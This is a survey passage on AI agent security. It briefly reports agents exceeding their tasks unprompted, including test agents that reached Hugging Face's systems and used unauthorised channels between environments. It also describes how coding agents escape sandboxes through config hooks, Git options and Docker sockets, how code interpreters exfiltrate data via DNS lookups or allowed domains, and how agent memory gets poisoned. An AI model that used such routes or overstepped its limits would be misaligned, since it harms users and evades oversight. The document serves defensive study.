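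Reading a file can be acceptable for one purpose and not for another. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) considers research software that an agent must build and run without seeing part of the source code. Under its rule, the compiler may open the protected files and its output may reach the agent, but the files themselves may not.

This is hard to enforce because the agent starts the compiler from its own command line, under the same user account. The compiler's error messages include lines from the files, and the program it produces contains their numerical constants. An agent that can edit the build instructions can make them print a protected file. Like Tymshare's compiler, this one needs more authority than the agent that runs it. A host administrator could add a finer rule to the kernel, but an ordinary user of the agent cannot, because all the containers share that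 kernel.

### When project files act as programs

Coding agents provide the best evidence on whether a sandbox protects its host. Their sandboxes usually let the agent write inside the project folder and protect the rest of the machine. That is enough to protect the host only if nothing outside the sandbox acts on what the agent writes.

Code editors constantly search a project's folder for programming tools, scan its history and load its settings. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) examines the consequences in the code editor Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. All three researchers work for Pillar Security, which sells software that tracks what agents write and which programs later run it. In almost all of their seven findings, the agent wrote or contacted something that a trusted program outside the sandbox then acted on, so the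 agent did not have to break the sandbox.

| Failure mode | Product | Assumption that failed | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of forbidden operations | Antigravity | The list covers every dangerous operation | Google lowered the severity |
| Configuration that acts as code | Cursor | Settings for automatic commands are only data | Cursor fixed it in 3.0.0 |
| Configuration that acts as code | Cursor | The editor can safely inspect Python tools in the project | Cursor fixed it |
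| Configuration that acts as code | Cursor | Git's settings are always in a folder with the usual name | Cursor fixed it in 3.0.0 |
| Configuration that acts as code | Antigravity | The strictest mode also covers tasks the editor runs later | Google lowered the severity |
| Command trusted by name | Codex | A command that normally reads can do nothing else | OpenAI fixed it in 0.95.0 and paid a bounty |
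| Privileged local service | Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI | Limits on the agent also limit the services it can contact | Cursor fixed it; OpenAI and Google did not treat it as a vulnerability in the default product |

Antigravity's sandbox was a Seatbelt profile that allowed everything by default and blocked a list of dangerous operations. This works only if the list covers every dangerous operation macOS makes possible, and Lisichkin found an omission. A profile can instead deny everything by default and allow only what the agent needs. Mistakes in that kind of profile tend to break a feature, which users notice, whereas a missing prohibition may go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

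Configuration files are a harder problem because developers have long used them to run the commands that build, test and launch a project. *The hook was already in the workspace* (Cohen, 2026) describes a case involving hooks, which are commands that run automatically at a set moment, such as the end of an agent's turn. For compatibility, Cursor accepted hooks in Claude Code's format from a settings file in the project folder. The agent could add a hook to that file, and Cursor then ran it outside the sandbox without asking for approval.

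*CVE-2026-48124 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, supports this account. It attributes the flaw to Cursor versions before 3.0.0 and says that the file could come from a malicious project or from the agent itself. Forkast reports a related problem in Claude Code, which processed a project's settings before asking the user whether to trust the project.

SentinelOne reports that Cursor 2.5 stopped the sandboxed agent from writing to the usual configuration files of Git, the program that records a project's history. Pillar found that the rule depended on the file's path, and Git will accept the same configuration from a folder with a different name.

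*Names Are Not Objects* measured how much such handoffs matter by testing 74 attacks against several configurations. Checks on paths, command names and network hosts blocked 8, and a sandbox around the agent's commands blocked 18. Eight attacks planted files for the developer to run later, and all eight worked once the developer ran them outside the sandbox. The researchers chose the attacks, so 18 out of 74 is weak evidence of how often a sandbox helps in practice. The result for planted files depends less on that choice, because those files run outside the sandbox.

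For the same reason, moving the agent into a virtual machine would not by itself solve the problem. The developer still wants the finished project on the host, and even copying it there can go wrong. Imperva's *CopyEscape* describes a flaw in Docker's copy command that let a malicious container create or overwrite files outside the destination the user had chosen. Docker confirmed that the flaw also affected copying from Docker Sandboxes.

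### Trusted commands and trusted services

Codex let one Git command run without approval because the command normally only displays information, but some Git options make an apparently harmless command write files or start other programs. Similar mistakes are common. A presentation published by Black Hat (2026) listed four ways to bypass the command checks in Claude Code, four in AWS's Kiro, three in Cursor, two in Gemini CLI and one in Codex. These counts partly reflect where the researchers looked, so they are not a ranking of the products.

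Checking the whole command may not be enough either. Docker, which sells its own sandboxes, describes a Cursor flaw in which untrusted text could lead the agent to change settings that later commands depended on. When the developer then approved an ordinary command, it ran the attacker's code, even though the command was displayed accurately. Cursor rated the flaw high severity and fixed it in version 2.3.

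The finding about local services concerned Docker Desktop, which runs containers on a developer's computer through a background service with wide access to the machine. Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI all used sandbox profiles that denied operations by default, but these controlled the agent's process and not the background service. The service could therefore do things for the agent that the profiles forbade.

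*One Docker socket to rule them all* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes how three vendors responded to nearly the same report. Cursor rated it high severity and fixed the problem. OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended and paid for the report, but classed it as informational because its current permission model blocks such services unless the user explicitly allows them. The Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already described the risk.

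Pillar's overview marks the finding as fixed, but according to Lisichkin, only Cursor changed its product in response. The matching official record, NVD's *CVE-2026-73218 Detail*, also covers only Cursor. Anthropic's documentation warns of a similar risk in Claude Code when users let the sandbox contact local services. Whether that is a vulnerability depends on whether users can be expected to know what those services can do, and many people who turn on a sandbox probably don't know.

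### How serious these escapes are

Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but lowered their severity because it considered the flaws difficult to exploit. An attacker would need to deceive the user, or the user would have to trust a repository that contained an injection. The Next Web reports that Google did not patch either flaw.

Google's reasoning is stronger for the flawed Seatbelt profile than for the finding about editor tasks. According to Lisichkin, the Seatbelt escape required the user to switch off Secure Mode, which is on by default, and to let the agent run every command without asking. The editor tasks attack bypassed Secure Mode, so the default setting did not prevent it. Developers also routinely open strangers' repositories, and protecting them when they do is one of the main reasons to have a sandbox. Google had fixed an earlier Secure Mode bypass, which CyberScoop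 covered in April 2026, so it evidently considers at least some of these bypasses likely enough to fix.

Pillar's evidence is also incomplete, because it shows what a misled agent could do to the host but not how often a stranger could mislead one. In the demonstrations that Lisichkin and Cohen describe, the researchers gave the agent its instructions directly. Both argue that the same instructions would work if hidden in a project's documentation, but they give no success rate.

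Academic work has produced similar results to Pillar's. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined eight coding agents and found 15 security issues. By combining them, the researchers could run any command they chose in five of the agents and steal data in four, with no action or approval from the user. The paper doesn't name the products because the vendors were still dealing with the reports. Versions from 2025 are also now old.

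Agents can also break a sandbox directly. The Hacker News' *Critical Cursor Flaws Could Let Prompt Injection Escape Sandbox and Run Commands* (2026) describes two flaws that the security company Cato found in Cursor's sandbox, both rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Cursor fixed them in version 3.0, released on 2 April, before their publication in July.

### Name lookups from a closed network

If a misled agent has already read private data, the network rules may be all that stops the data from leaving. Amazon Web Services (AWS) includes a code interpreter in its Bedrock AgentCore service that runs code for customers' agents and has a network setting called sandbox mode. Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* quotes AWS documentation that described this mode as providing "complete isolation", but Sonrai found that code could still reach S3, Amazon's storage service.

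BeyondTrust (2026) found another opening in sandbox mode, which blocked ordinary outside connections but still let code look up domain names. A lookup turns a name such as example.com into a numeric address, and the request can reach a server that the domain's owner controls. Both the name in the request and the address in the reply can carry other information. The researchers used lookups to send commands to the interpreter and get data out, while the interpreter reported that it had no network access.

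The kind of sandbox made no difference. Each interpreter ran in its own microVM, and BeyondTrust, which sells access-control products, praised that part of the design. A separate kernel keeps code away from the host but doesn't stop it from using a network service that the host deliberately provides.

How much an attacker could steal depended on the interpreter's permissions. AWS's starter kit included a default role that could read every S3 bucket in the customer's account and had full access to the account's DynamoDB databases and stored secrets. Granting only the permissions the interpreter needed would have limited the loss, even with name lookups open.

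BeyondTrust reported the problem in September 2025. AWS deployed a fix on 1 November but withdrew it within weeks, and in December it decided to change the documentation instead. AWS said that its services were operating as expected and that lookups were enabled so that code could use S3, although it rated the problem 7.5 out of 10. BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026, and AWS closed the route on 15 April. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* predates that fix and describes the behaviour as something customers must work around.

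AWS had a technical reason to leave name lookups on, because S3 needs them, but it was wrong to tell customers that the network was closed. Its *Resource management* page now describes sandbox mode as providing "limited external network access". An automated AWS test of customers' settings, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, fails sandbox mode for not providing a private network.

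AWS's *Network architecture*, documentation for a sample system, warns that a filter on name lookups does not stop code from connecting directly to a numeric address. *Tracekit Box* lists other ways around name-based filters. For example, an allowed name may lead to a machine on the private network, or its address may change between the check and the connection.

### When an allowed address receives stolen data

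A network filter can also work as designed and still let data out. *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) describes an attack on Claude.ai that the security company Oasis reported to Anthropic and published in March. Claude's code sandbox blocked most of the internet but allowed connections to Anthropic's programming interface, which accepts file uploads from any Anthropic customer, including an attacker. A misled Claude could search the user's past conversations, collect private details and upload them to the attacker's account.

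The attack needed no connected email account or other added tool. As in EchoLeak, the data left through one of the vendor's own services. Anthropic fixed the injection flaw that started the attack. According to Luz's account, which Oasis updated in May, work on the remaining issues was still under way.

Anthropic had received earlier warnings about the allowed address. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* described the problem in 2025, and OODA Loop's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* says Anthropic initially dismissed the report but later accepted it. In January 2026, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated the same weakness in Claude Cowork, as Willison noted at the time. Running Cowork in a full virtual machine did not help, because its network rules also allowed Anthropic's address.

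Anthropic eventually changed Cowork's network rules. According to InfoQ, a proxy now accepts requests to Anthropic only if they carry the session token issued to Cowork's virtual machine. Because the proxy checks whose account a request uses as well as where it is going, an attacker's credentials no longer work. Anthropic concluded that allowing a domain means allowing every function that outsiders can use through it.

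The same repair is difficult for most domains on an allowlist because the sandbox's vendor doesn't own them. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's filter restricts domains but doesn't otherwise inspect the traffic, and allowing a broad domain such as github.com could let data out. Coding agents often need GitHub, where anyone can open an account. Some mistakes are easier to avoid. For example, Willison reports that the default allowlist for Antigravity's browser tool included a site whose purpose is to record incoming requests for anyone who sets up a page there.

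In Lampson's terms, a name lookup is a covert channel, while the upload to Anthropic resembles a service writing its customer's data to a file in the service owner's directory.

### Agents that overstep unprompted

An agent can exceed its task even when no outsider has misled it, as Claude did in the real cases Anthropic used to test auto mode. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing reached the real systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

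The assumption that a model gives each piece of text the right level of authority matters only when content misleads the agent. A model that never mistook an email for its user's instructions could still take actions the user hadn't authorized, and an injection detector would find nothing to flag.

Permissions and sandboxes have to hold whether or not the agent has been misled. An editor that runs commands from a project file will run them whether the agent wrote the file at a stranger's suggestion or to save its user some work. Anthropic therefore aims for limits that do not depend on the cause, according to its overview as quoted by Willison. A credential that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether the cause is a user, an attacker, or the model finding an unexpected route on its own.

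A control can still work better against one problem than the other. Cowork's check on session tokens stops an attacker from receiving files in his own account, but it would not stop Claude from deleting files inside the virtual machine, because deleting them requires no outside account.

The two problems also test a sandbox in different ways. A stranger usually has to prepare instructions without seeing the victim's machine, while an agent trying to finish a task can try a command, read the error and try something else. This is one reason Cohen and colleagues distrust lists of forbidden operations. As models improve, they may become less likely to obey the surveyor's hidden instructions but more likely to find an operation that the list's author forgot to forbid.

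## Does what an agent remembers stay with the right session and user?

Designers assume that what an agent stores in one session, or for one user, reaches other sessions and users only where they intended. The assumption fails if an outsider's text gets into the store and steers a later session, or if one user's private data turns up in another user's session. A harness can delete a sandbox at the end of each task, along with anything a misled agent left inside it, but memory has to outlast the task to be useful.

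### What an agent keeps, and who can write to it

Agents keep text in several kinds of store, and one product may combine them. Conversation history records what the user, the model and the tools have produced. Long-term memory holds selected facts, such as the mail assistant's note that its user likes short replies. A retrieval index holds a larger collection, such as documents or old conversations, split into passages. The harness represents each passage as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then fetches the passages closest in meaning to the user's current question. A shared store serves several agents or users at once.

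| Store | Who can put text into it | Who reads it later | What designers assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | The user, the model, and anyone whose text a tool fetched | The same conversation, or later ones if the harness keeps the log | Old text is no more dangerous than it was when new |
| Long-term memory | The model, or a second model that extracts facts | Every later session with that user | Entries reflect what the user said or wants |
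| Retrieval index | Anyone who can get a document or message into the collection | Any session with a similar question | A relevant passage is also a safe one |
| Shared store | Every agent or user with write access | The other agents or users | Writers are honest, and readers are entitled to what they find |

Long-term memory may not be the safest of these, even though only the assistant writes to it, because the assistant writes down things it has read. For example, its note that the surveyor quotes prices without tax comes from the surveyor's email, but the store may record only that the assistant saved it.

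### An injection that waits

Memory poisoning means planting text in an agent's memory to influence a later session. When the text arrives in an email or web page, the attack is indirect prompt injection with a delayed effect.

The delay helps the attacker in two ways. When the assistant first reads an email, the harness puts it under a tool tag, so defences against untrusted tool output apply. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trojan Hippo Bench* that the harness loads a stored entry into the system prompt of later sessions, where models have learned to give text a high degree of trust. Training a model to respect the instruction hierarchy can then help the attacker. The delay also lets the attacker wait for a conversation worth stealing.

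To measure this, the researchers built a simulated assistant that could read and send email. The attacker sent it one message. After the assistant read the message, the researchers ran up to 100 harmless sessions. The user then gave the assistant personal details while asking for help with taxes, health, finances, a legal matter or identity documents. An attack counted as successful only if the assistant emailed all of those details to the attacker.

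An automated search, similar to the one Nasr and colleagues used, wrote the malicious emails. It tried eight variants at a time for up to 40 rounds, and ran separately for each topic, type of memory and defence. The researchers then tested the best email from each run on cases not used in the search. The table gives the results after 100 harmless sessions, with no defence. The researchers didn't run the search against GPT-5, but tested it with the emails written for GPT-5 Mini.

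| Type of memory | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of notes that the model saves with a tool | 85% | 15% | 5% |
| Facts that a second model extracts | 80% | 85% | 0% |
| A retrieval index of old conversations | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| The full history, minus the oldest text once it is full | 100% | 60% | 35% |
| No memory | 5% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's headline range of 85% to 100% uses only the result from each fully tested model's worst type of memory. GPT-5 Mini's rate ranged from 15% to 85% depending on the memory design. When memory is a list of notes, an email's content is stored only if the model saves something from it, while the other designs store text automatically. That may explain GPT-5 Mini's low rate with the list, though Gemini did badly with it too.

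Success rates did not decline steadily as harmless sessions accumulated, but they varied a lot with the order of those sessions. Across 20 shuffled orders, the standard deviation was 43 percentage points for the retrieval index and 33 for the full history. Each figure in the table is based on 20 test cases run three times, so a single case can account for a five-point gap.

The attacker knew the assistant's system prompt, tools and memory design. Someone could work out some of this by practising on their own account. Das and colleagues did not test any Claude models, and OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

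Researchers have carried out similar attacks on real products. *HackedGPT*, from the security software vendor Tenable, lists seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques in ChatGPT, including ways to steal private information from users' stored memories and to make an attack persist. Das and colleagues cite other demonstrations against ChatGPT and Gemini, and describe most of this work as proofs of concept that surfaced briefly before vendors patched the flaws.

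### When users share one memory

In the Trojan Hippo experiment, the memory belonged to one user and the attacker had to reach it by email. If many users share a memory, the attacker can be one of them.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack on agents that learn from past work. After each request, the harness saves the user's question and the model's reasoning. When a similar question arrives, the harness retrieves a few of these records and shows them to the model as examples to follow.

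One of the agents fetches hospital records. The attacker wants it to return patient B's data whenever someone asks about patient A. He cannot edit the agent's memory, so he asks questions that lead the agent to state in its reasoning that A's data is now filed under B. The harness saves that reasoning as a record of past work. When another user later asks about patient A, the model finds past examples of looking up B instead, and it does the same.

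The researchers tested three agents on four sets of tasks. On average, 98.2% of the malicious questions produced a poisoned record, and the agents then answered 76.8% of later questions about the target with the corrupted reasoning. That share ranged from 57.0% for one set of patient swaps to 98.9% for a shopping agent that recommended the wrong product.

These agents mostly ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old, and their memories were small. The hospital agent began with four records and then stored 15 malicious questions among 50 ordinary ones. In a follow-up on patient swaps, raising the ordinary questions from 25 to 100 cut the attack's success rate from 68.9% to 31.1%. The rate stayed above 80% for medication swaps and shopping. A real hospital's memory would be far larger, and the trend on patient swaps suggests the attacker would need many more malicious records there.

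The attack also needs a memory that all users share. Dong and colleagues say such designs are common and name several research agents. Their best-known example, ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting, is less convincing. It lets OpenAI use conversations for training, but it does not load one user's memories into another user's context window.

### A graph of permitted flows

Data can also cross between users without an attacker or the use of a forbidden tool. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cooking assistant that stores the grocery budget User A tells it, then mentions that budget to User B in a later session.

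Their definition of data isolation starts from a graph whose points are sources: users, files, databases, tools, websites and the agent itself. An arrow from one source to another means that the system permits that flow. If $R$ is the set of arrows, then an agent that sends information $x$ to a set of destinations $D$ respects data isolation when

$$(s, s') \in R \quad \text{for every } s \in \mathcal{L}(x) \text{ and every } s' \in D$$

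Here $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the set of sources that $x$ came from. For the budget, $\mathcal{L}(x)$ contains only A's budget and $D$ contains only User B. The graph has no arrow from A's budget to B, so the reply breaks the rule. If A had asked, the same reply would be allowed, because the graph has an arrow from A's budget to A.

The rule checks every pair of source and recipient. Suppose the reply to B combines a recipe from a public blog with A's budget. Only the recipe is allowed to flow to B, so the whole reply fails the check until the assistant takes the budget out. The same check would catch the Trojan Hippo attack, because the graph has no arrow from the user's tax details to a stranger's address.

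When the paper introduces the graph, an arrow from User A to her calendar means that she may read it, but in the isolation rule, arrows run from the data to whoever receives it. So anyone implementing the rule would have to keep permission to read a source separate from permission to send its contents somewhere.

Computing $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the bigger difficulty. If the assistant suggests lentils to User B because A's tight budget is in its context window, A's data has influenced the reply without appearing in it. Attention blends everything in the window, so nobody can determine the true set of sources from the output. Siu and colleagues accept this and call $\mathcal{L}$ an oracle, an ideal function that specifies what a perfect check would need to know. They expect real systems to approximate it. One safe approximation is to count everything in the context window as a source. Under that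 rule, the assistant cannot answer B at all while A's budget is in the window, so the harness has to keep the budget out.

Siu and colleagues also observe that benchmarks usually reset the agent between tasks, which hides this kind of failure. In one test, User A stores her budget and the agent passes. The tester then wipes the agent's state, so when User B asks for a recipe in the next test, the budget is gone and the agent passes again. The leak can occur only if memory persists between the two sessions. To detect it, a tester could store a distinctive value as one user, keep the memory, log in as another user and look for the value in everything the agent produces. The Trojan Hippo tests keep the memory between sessions but have only one user. MINJA has several users but measures corrupted answers, not accidental disclosures.

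### Separate containers with a service in common

Users' data can also mix through components that people don't usually think of as memory. In September 2026, the security company Check Point reported that two ChatGPT accounts could exchange data through a service that delivers software packages.

TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that ChatGPT runs code in containers, and that containers from different accounts cannot contact each other. Code often needs extra software packages, but OpenAI did not want to give the containers direct internet access. It sent their package requests through an internal copy of Artifactory, a product that stores and distributes packages. Containers from different accounts could all reach that copy.

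Artifactory lets users attach short pieces of text, called properties, to the items it stores. According to IlSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account*, the credentials in each container could change some properties as well as download packages. Check Point wrote a property from one account and read it from another.

The attacker could leave a task in the properties, and the victim's ChatGPT would read it, carry it out with the victim's permissions and leave the result in the same place. In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT fetched email data from the victim's connected Gmail account while answering an ordinary question. Medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026) reports that the only visible sign was a label beside the reply, which appeared in the log after the data had been read.

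According to IlSoftware.it, an attacker could read a victim's mail only after getting text into the victim's session, for example through a shared conversation, a copied prompt or a custom version of ChatGPT. The data the attacker could reach then depended on which apps the victim had connected. The attack combined an ordinary prompt injection with a broken separation between users.

OpenAI confirmed that it had decommissioned the Artifactory copy involved. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* adds that the channel was already closed when Check Point finished its report. These accounts all rely on Check Point's research and only summarize OpenAI's reply.

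Check Point also links its finding to the agents that reached Hugging Face's systems in July. OpenAI had found that agents in separate test environments were communicating through channels it had not authorised. According to medianet, Check Point claims both cases came from the same internal service. InfoCom's *Έρευνα της Check Point αποκαλύπτει κρυφό κανάλι στο ChatGPT* (2026) says the technical mechanisms differed but a shared internal service carried the messages in both cases. Both accounts can be true if the agents and the researchers used different features of the same service.

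This kind of sharing goes against Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism. In the graph of permitted flows, the attacker's container and the victim's were both allowed to contact Artifactory, so a check that treats Artifactory as the source of whatever it returns would approve both steps of the leak. To catch it, the check has to trace each property back to the account that wrote it. Read-only credentials would have been simpler, since the containers only needed to download packages.

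### Shared prompt caches

Customers of a model may also share a prompt cache. Many requests begin with the same long text, such as a developer's standing instructions. A provider can save the intermediate results the model computes for that text and reuse them when another request begins with the same tokens, so the later reply starts sooner.

If all customers share one cache, the delay before a reply carries information about other customers' prompts, which makes it a covert channel in Lampson's terms. A stranger can guess how someone else's prompt begins, send that text and time the reply. A fast start suggests that somebody sent the same text recently.

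A stranger probing a shared cache learns only whether a guess was right, so a long private letter is fairly safe. A standard form with one unknown field is less safe, because he can try each likely value. A provider can prevent this by giving each customer a separate cache, but it then has to repeat some computation whenever two customers send the same text, which costs money and slows some replies.

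### How well the remedies work

Research on protecting memory lags behind research on attacking it. In *Clawed and Dangerous*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 papers on agent security and related engineering, 37 of them preprints. They found the field fairly mature at describing attacks but weak on keeping persistent memory trustworthy.

Separate stores are the simplest remedy for leaks between users. The harness can identify the logged-in user, so ordinary code can open only that user's store. This prevents the grocery leak and stops MINJA in the form its designers tested. Dong and colleagues object that an attacker could get around the separation by taking over the victim's account. But an attacker who did that could also read the victim's data directly, and the remedy for that is better account security. A real drawback is that agents can no longer learn from other users'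 requests.

Jing and colleagues suggest that partitioning memory may protect groups of agents better than filtering prompts does. They cite Trojan Hippo as evidence about shared memory, but that experiment tested a single user's assistant. Separate stores would not have stopped the attack, because the attacker's text was in that user's own store.

Das and colleagues tested four remedies for that problem. The table gives their results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a retrieval index. The third column shows the assistant's average success on seven kinds of ordinary task.

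| Remedy | Attack success | Ordinary tasks | What suffers most |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | |
| Store only the user's own messages | 5% | 89% | Recalling the assistant's earlier suggestions |
| Store nothing more once a session has read the inbox | 5% | 71% | Recalling anything from such a session |
| Limit each entry to 80 characters | 30% | 89% | No single task |
| Mark entries from untrusted sessions, and block sending once one is loaded | 0% | 71% | Replying after reading the inbox |

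The first two remedies check what is written to memory. The 5% that remains may not come from memory, since Gemini also sent the data to the attacker in 5% of tests when it had no memory. Both checks would stop the mail assistant from keeping its note about the surveyor's tax, because the note came from his email. The length limit is the least dependable remedy. With the list of notes, it left Gemini's attack success rate at 85%, because the search found emails that fit within the limit.

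The last remedy records where each memory entry came from and uses that record when the entry is read. A session becomes tainted when the assistant reads the inbox or loads a tainted entry, and it stays tainted until it ends. Everything the assistant saves in a tainted session is also tainted, and the harness blocks the session from sending email. Das and colleagues prove that the delayed attack cannot succeed under these rules. The malicious entry is tainted because it was saved in a session where the assistant had read the inbox. Loading it taints the later session, so the harness blocks the email that would carry the data out. The proof assumes that the taint follows the content everywhere, including when the agent rewrites it.

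These rules have serious drawbacks. The surveyor request would fail, because reading his email taints the session and the assistant can then no longer reply unless the user steps in. The taint also spreads, because any session that loads a tainted entry marks everything it saves. The rules stop email from leaving, but a false entry can still mislead the user, which is enough for MINJA to succeed.

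A model can instead judge each entry by its content. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag suspicious questions before the agent stored them. With an instruction written for the patient swaps, it caught 131 of 135 malicious questions on that task and none of 135 on the shopping task. With a general instruction, it caught 123 of the 135 patient swaps but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions. Other defences compare related memories when the agent retrieves them and treat any that differ from the rest as suspect, which may fail if an attacker has planted 15 similar records.

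An attack can also fail because the model declines to act, so a low success rate may reveal little about the memory defence. *PerMIT* (2026), which proposes a memory system with its own reader and a confirmation step, addresses this in its tests on the Trojan Hippo cases. Besides running the whole agent, its test program takes an address that the reader has pulled from memory and tries to pass it directly to the email tool. This tests the check on sending even when the model would not have tried to send anything.

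Deleting memories after a set time limits how long a poisoned entry can do harm. The Trojan Hippo attack still worked after 100 sessions, so entries would have to expire quickly to stop it, and the assistant would then also lose preferences its user wanted it to keep. Even quick expiry may not help in a shared memory, where an attacker can plant a record just before the victim arrives. A user can also delete entries she does not recognise, but only if she can read the store. Das and colleagues note that she can inspect a list of notes but could not find poisoned text in a retrieval index.

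## Can the separation be enforced outside the model?

The strictest memory rule that Das and colleagues tested blocks outgoing email once the assistant has read its inbox, whether or not the model detects anything suspicious. Other researchers have built whole agents that also rely on controls outside the model. They assume that a stranger's text can make a model produce any output, and they use ordinary code to limit what that output can do.

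Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue in a 2025 paper on design patterns that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must have no way to trigger a harmful action. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) summarises this principle and adds his own, blunter assumption that anyone who gets text into a model's context window controls everything the model writes next, including its tool calls.

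An agent can meet this standard by choosing its actions before it reads anything untrusted. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to email today's schedule to her boss, John Doe. The agent settles on two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email John, before it opens the calendar. A malicious calendar entry could corrupt the body of the email, but the email would still go to John.

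### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed an early design of this kind with two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted content. The quarantined model processes untrusted content and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes data between them.

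Suppose the user requests a summary of her latest email. The privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the email, and the controller stores it as VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller passes the email to the quarantined model, stores the reply as VAR2 and returns only the name VAR2 to the privileged model. Finally, the privileged model instructs the controller to display VAR2, without having seen any of the email's text.

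Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it on, because a fixed category name cannot contain a hidden instruction.

He called his solution "pretty bad". It makes software more complicated, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes all the protection. The displayed summary could also trick the user into copying private data onto an attacker's website.

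### A separate model for each application

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) separates applications by giving each one its own model and context window. Most assistants instead load every application's description and data into one context window, so an email can affect what happens in the user's cloud storage. In IsolateGPT, a central hub receives the user's request, plans which applications the request needs, and passes requests between them in a fixed format, with the user's permission.

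When a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the plan contains one search of the mailbox. If a malicious email leads the mail application to request a file from cloud storage, that request does not match the plan, and the user sees a warning.

Conference slides by Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2025), also titled *IsolateGPT*, report tests on a benchmark of indirect injections. Attacks that tried to steal data through a tool succeeded 34.4% of the time without isolation and between 0% and 15.2% with it. For attacks that tried to misuse a tool, the rate fell from 23.2% to between 0% and 5.6%. IsolateGPT showed a permission warning for every potential attack, so the 0% rates presumably depend on users heeding the warnings, but users of other agents approve nearly every prompt they see.

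In tests, IsolateGPT handled ordinary requests about as well as a version without isolation. Isolation added less than 30% to the response time for roughly three-quarters of these requests, and the delay was longer when a request involved more tools.

The design does not separate what happens inside one application. The mail application's model reads the surveyor's email and can also search the mailbox and send messages, so an instruction hidden in that email could make the model forward other emails without contacting another application.

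### A plan that remembers where its data came from

In a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out a gap in the two-model pattern. Suppose a user asks her assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both the document's name and Bob's address. The privileged model never reads the notes, but the quarantined model has to extract the address from them. An attacker who can edit the notes can make that model return his own address. The assistant then runs every step in the planned order but sends the document to the attacker.

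Their system, CaMeL, closes this gap by tracking data as well as fixing the steps. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a request to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting. The privileged model writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, that fetches the email, has a quarantined model extract an address and sends the reminder. A custom interpreter runs the program and records which values each new value came from.

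The address came from an email, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted. The policy for sending email requires a trusted recipient. If the user's policies already treat the address as trusted, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the interpreter can ask her before sending it.

CaMeL also has a privacy benefit. The model that reads the email doesn't need to be as capable as the one that plans, so it can be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company that supplies the planning model then sees only the user's request.

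The CaMeL paper does not claim to have solved prompt injection. Someone has to write and maintain the policies, and frequent requests for approval may wear users down.

### Labels for trust and secrecy

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, applies an explicit rule to every piece of data. Information-flow control means labelling data by trustworthiness and secrecy, and checking the labels before the data is used. Each value in FIDES has an integrity label, which records whether it is trusted, and a confidentiality label, which can list who may read it. If an agent produces a value $z$ from inputs $x_1$ to $x_k$, the labels follow this rule:

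$$u(z) = \max\big(u(x_1), \dots, u(x_k)\big) \qquad R(z) = R(x_1) \cap \dots \cap R(x_k)$$

Here $u$ is 0 for trusted data and 1 for untrusted data, and $R$ is the set of people who may read the value. A result is therefore untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted, and only people who may read every input may read the result. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

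For a language model, the safe course is again to treat everything in the context window as an input to whatever the model writes next. If the model that plans the work reads one untrusted email, everything it writes afterwards is untrusted too.

FIDES avoids this by hiding data. When a tool returns something that would change the context window's label, the harness stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or to a quarantined model. Unlike CaMeL's planner, it can also read the variable and choose its next step based on the contents. Reading it makes the planner's context window untrusted, however, and the harness will then block many later calls.

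Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The first allows a consequential action only if the decision to take it and the values it uses are trusted. The second allows a message to be sent only if every recipient is entitled to read its contents.

The surveyor request conflicts with the second policy. Only the user may read the budget, and whether the surveyor's quote fits is derived from it, so the label rule forbids telling him. FIDES also lets labels record a value's type, so a developer can write a policy that allows a yes-or-no answer. Such an answer can reveal only one bit about the budget, while free text can reveal all of it.

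### Sending Anna her file

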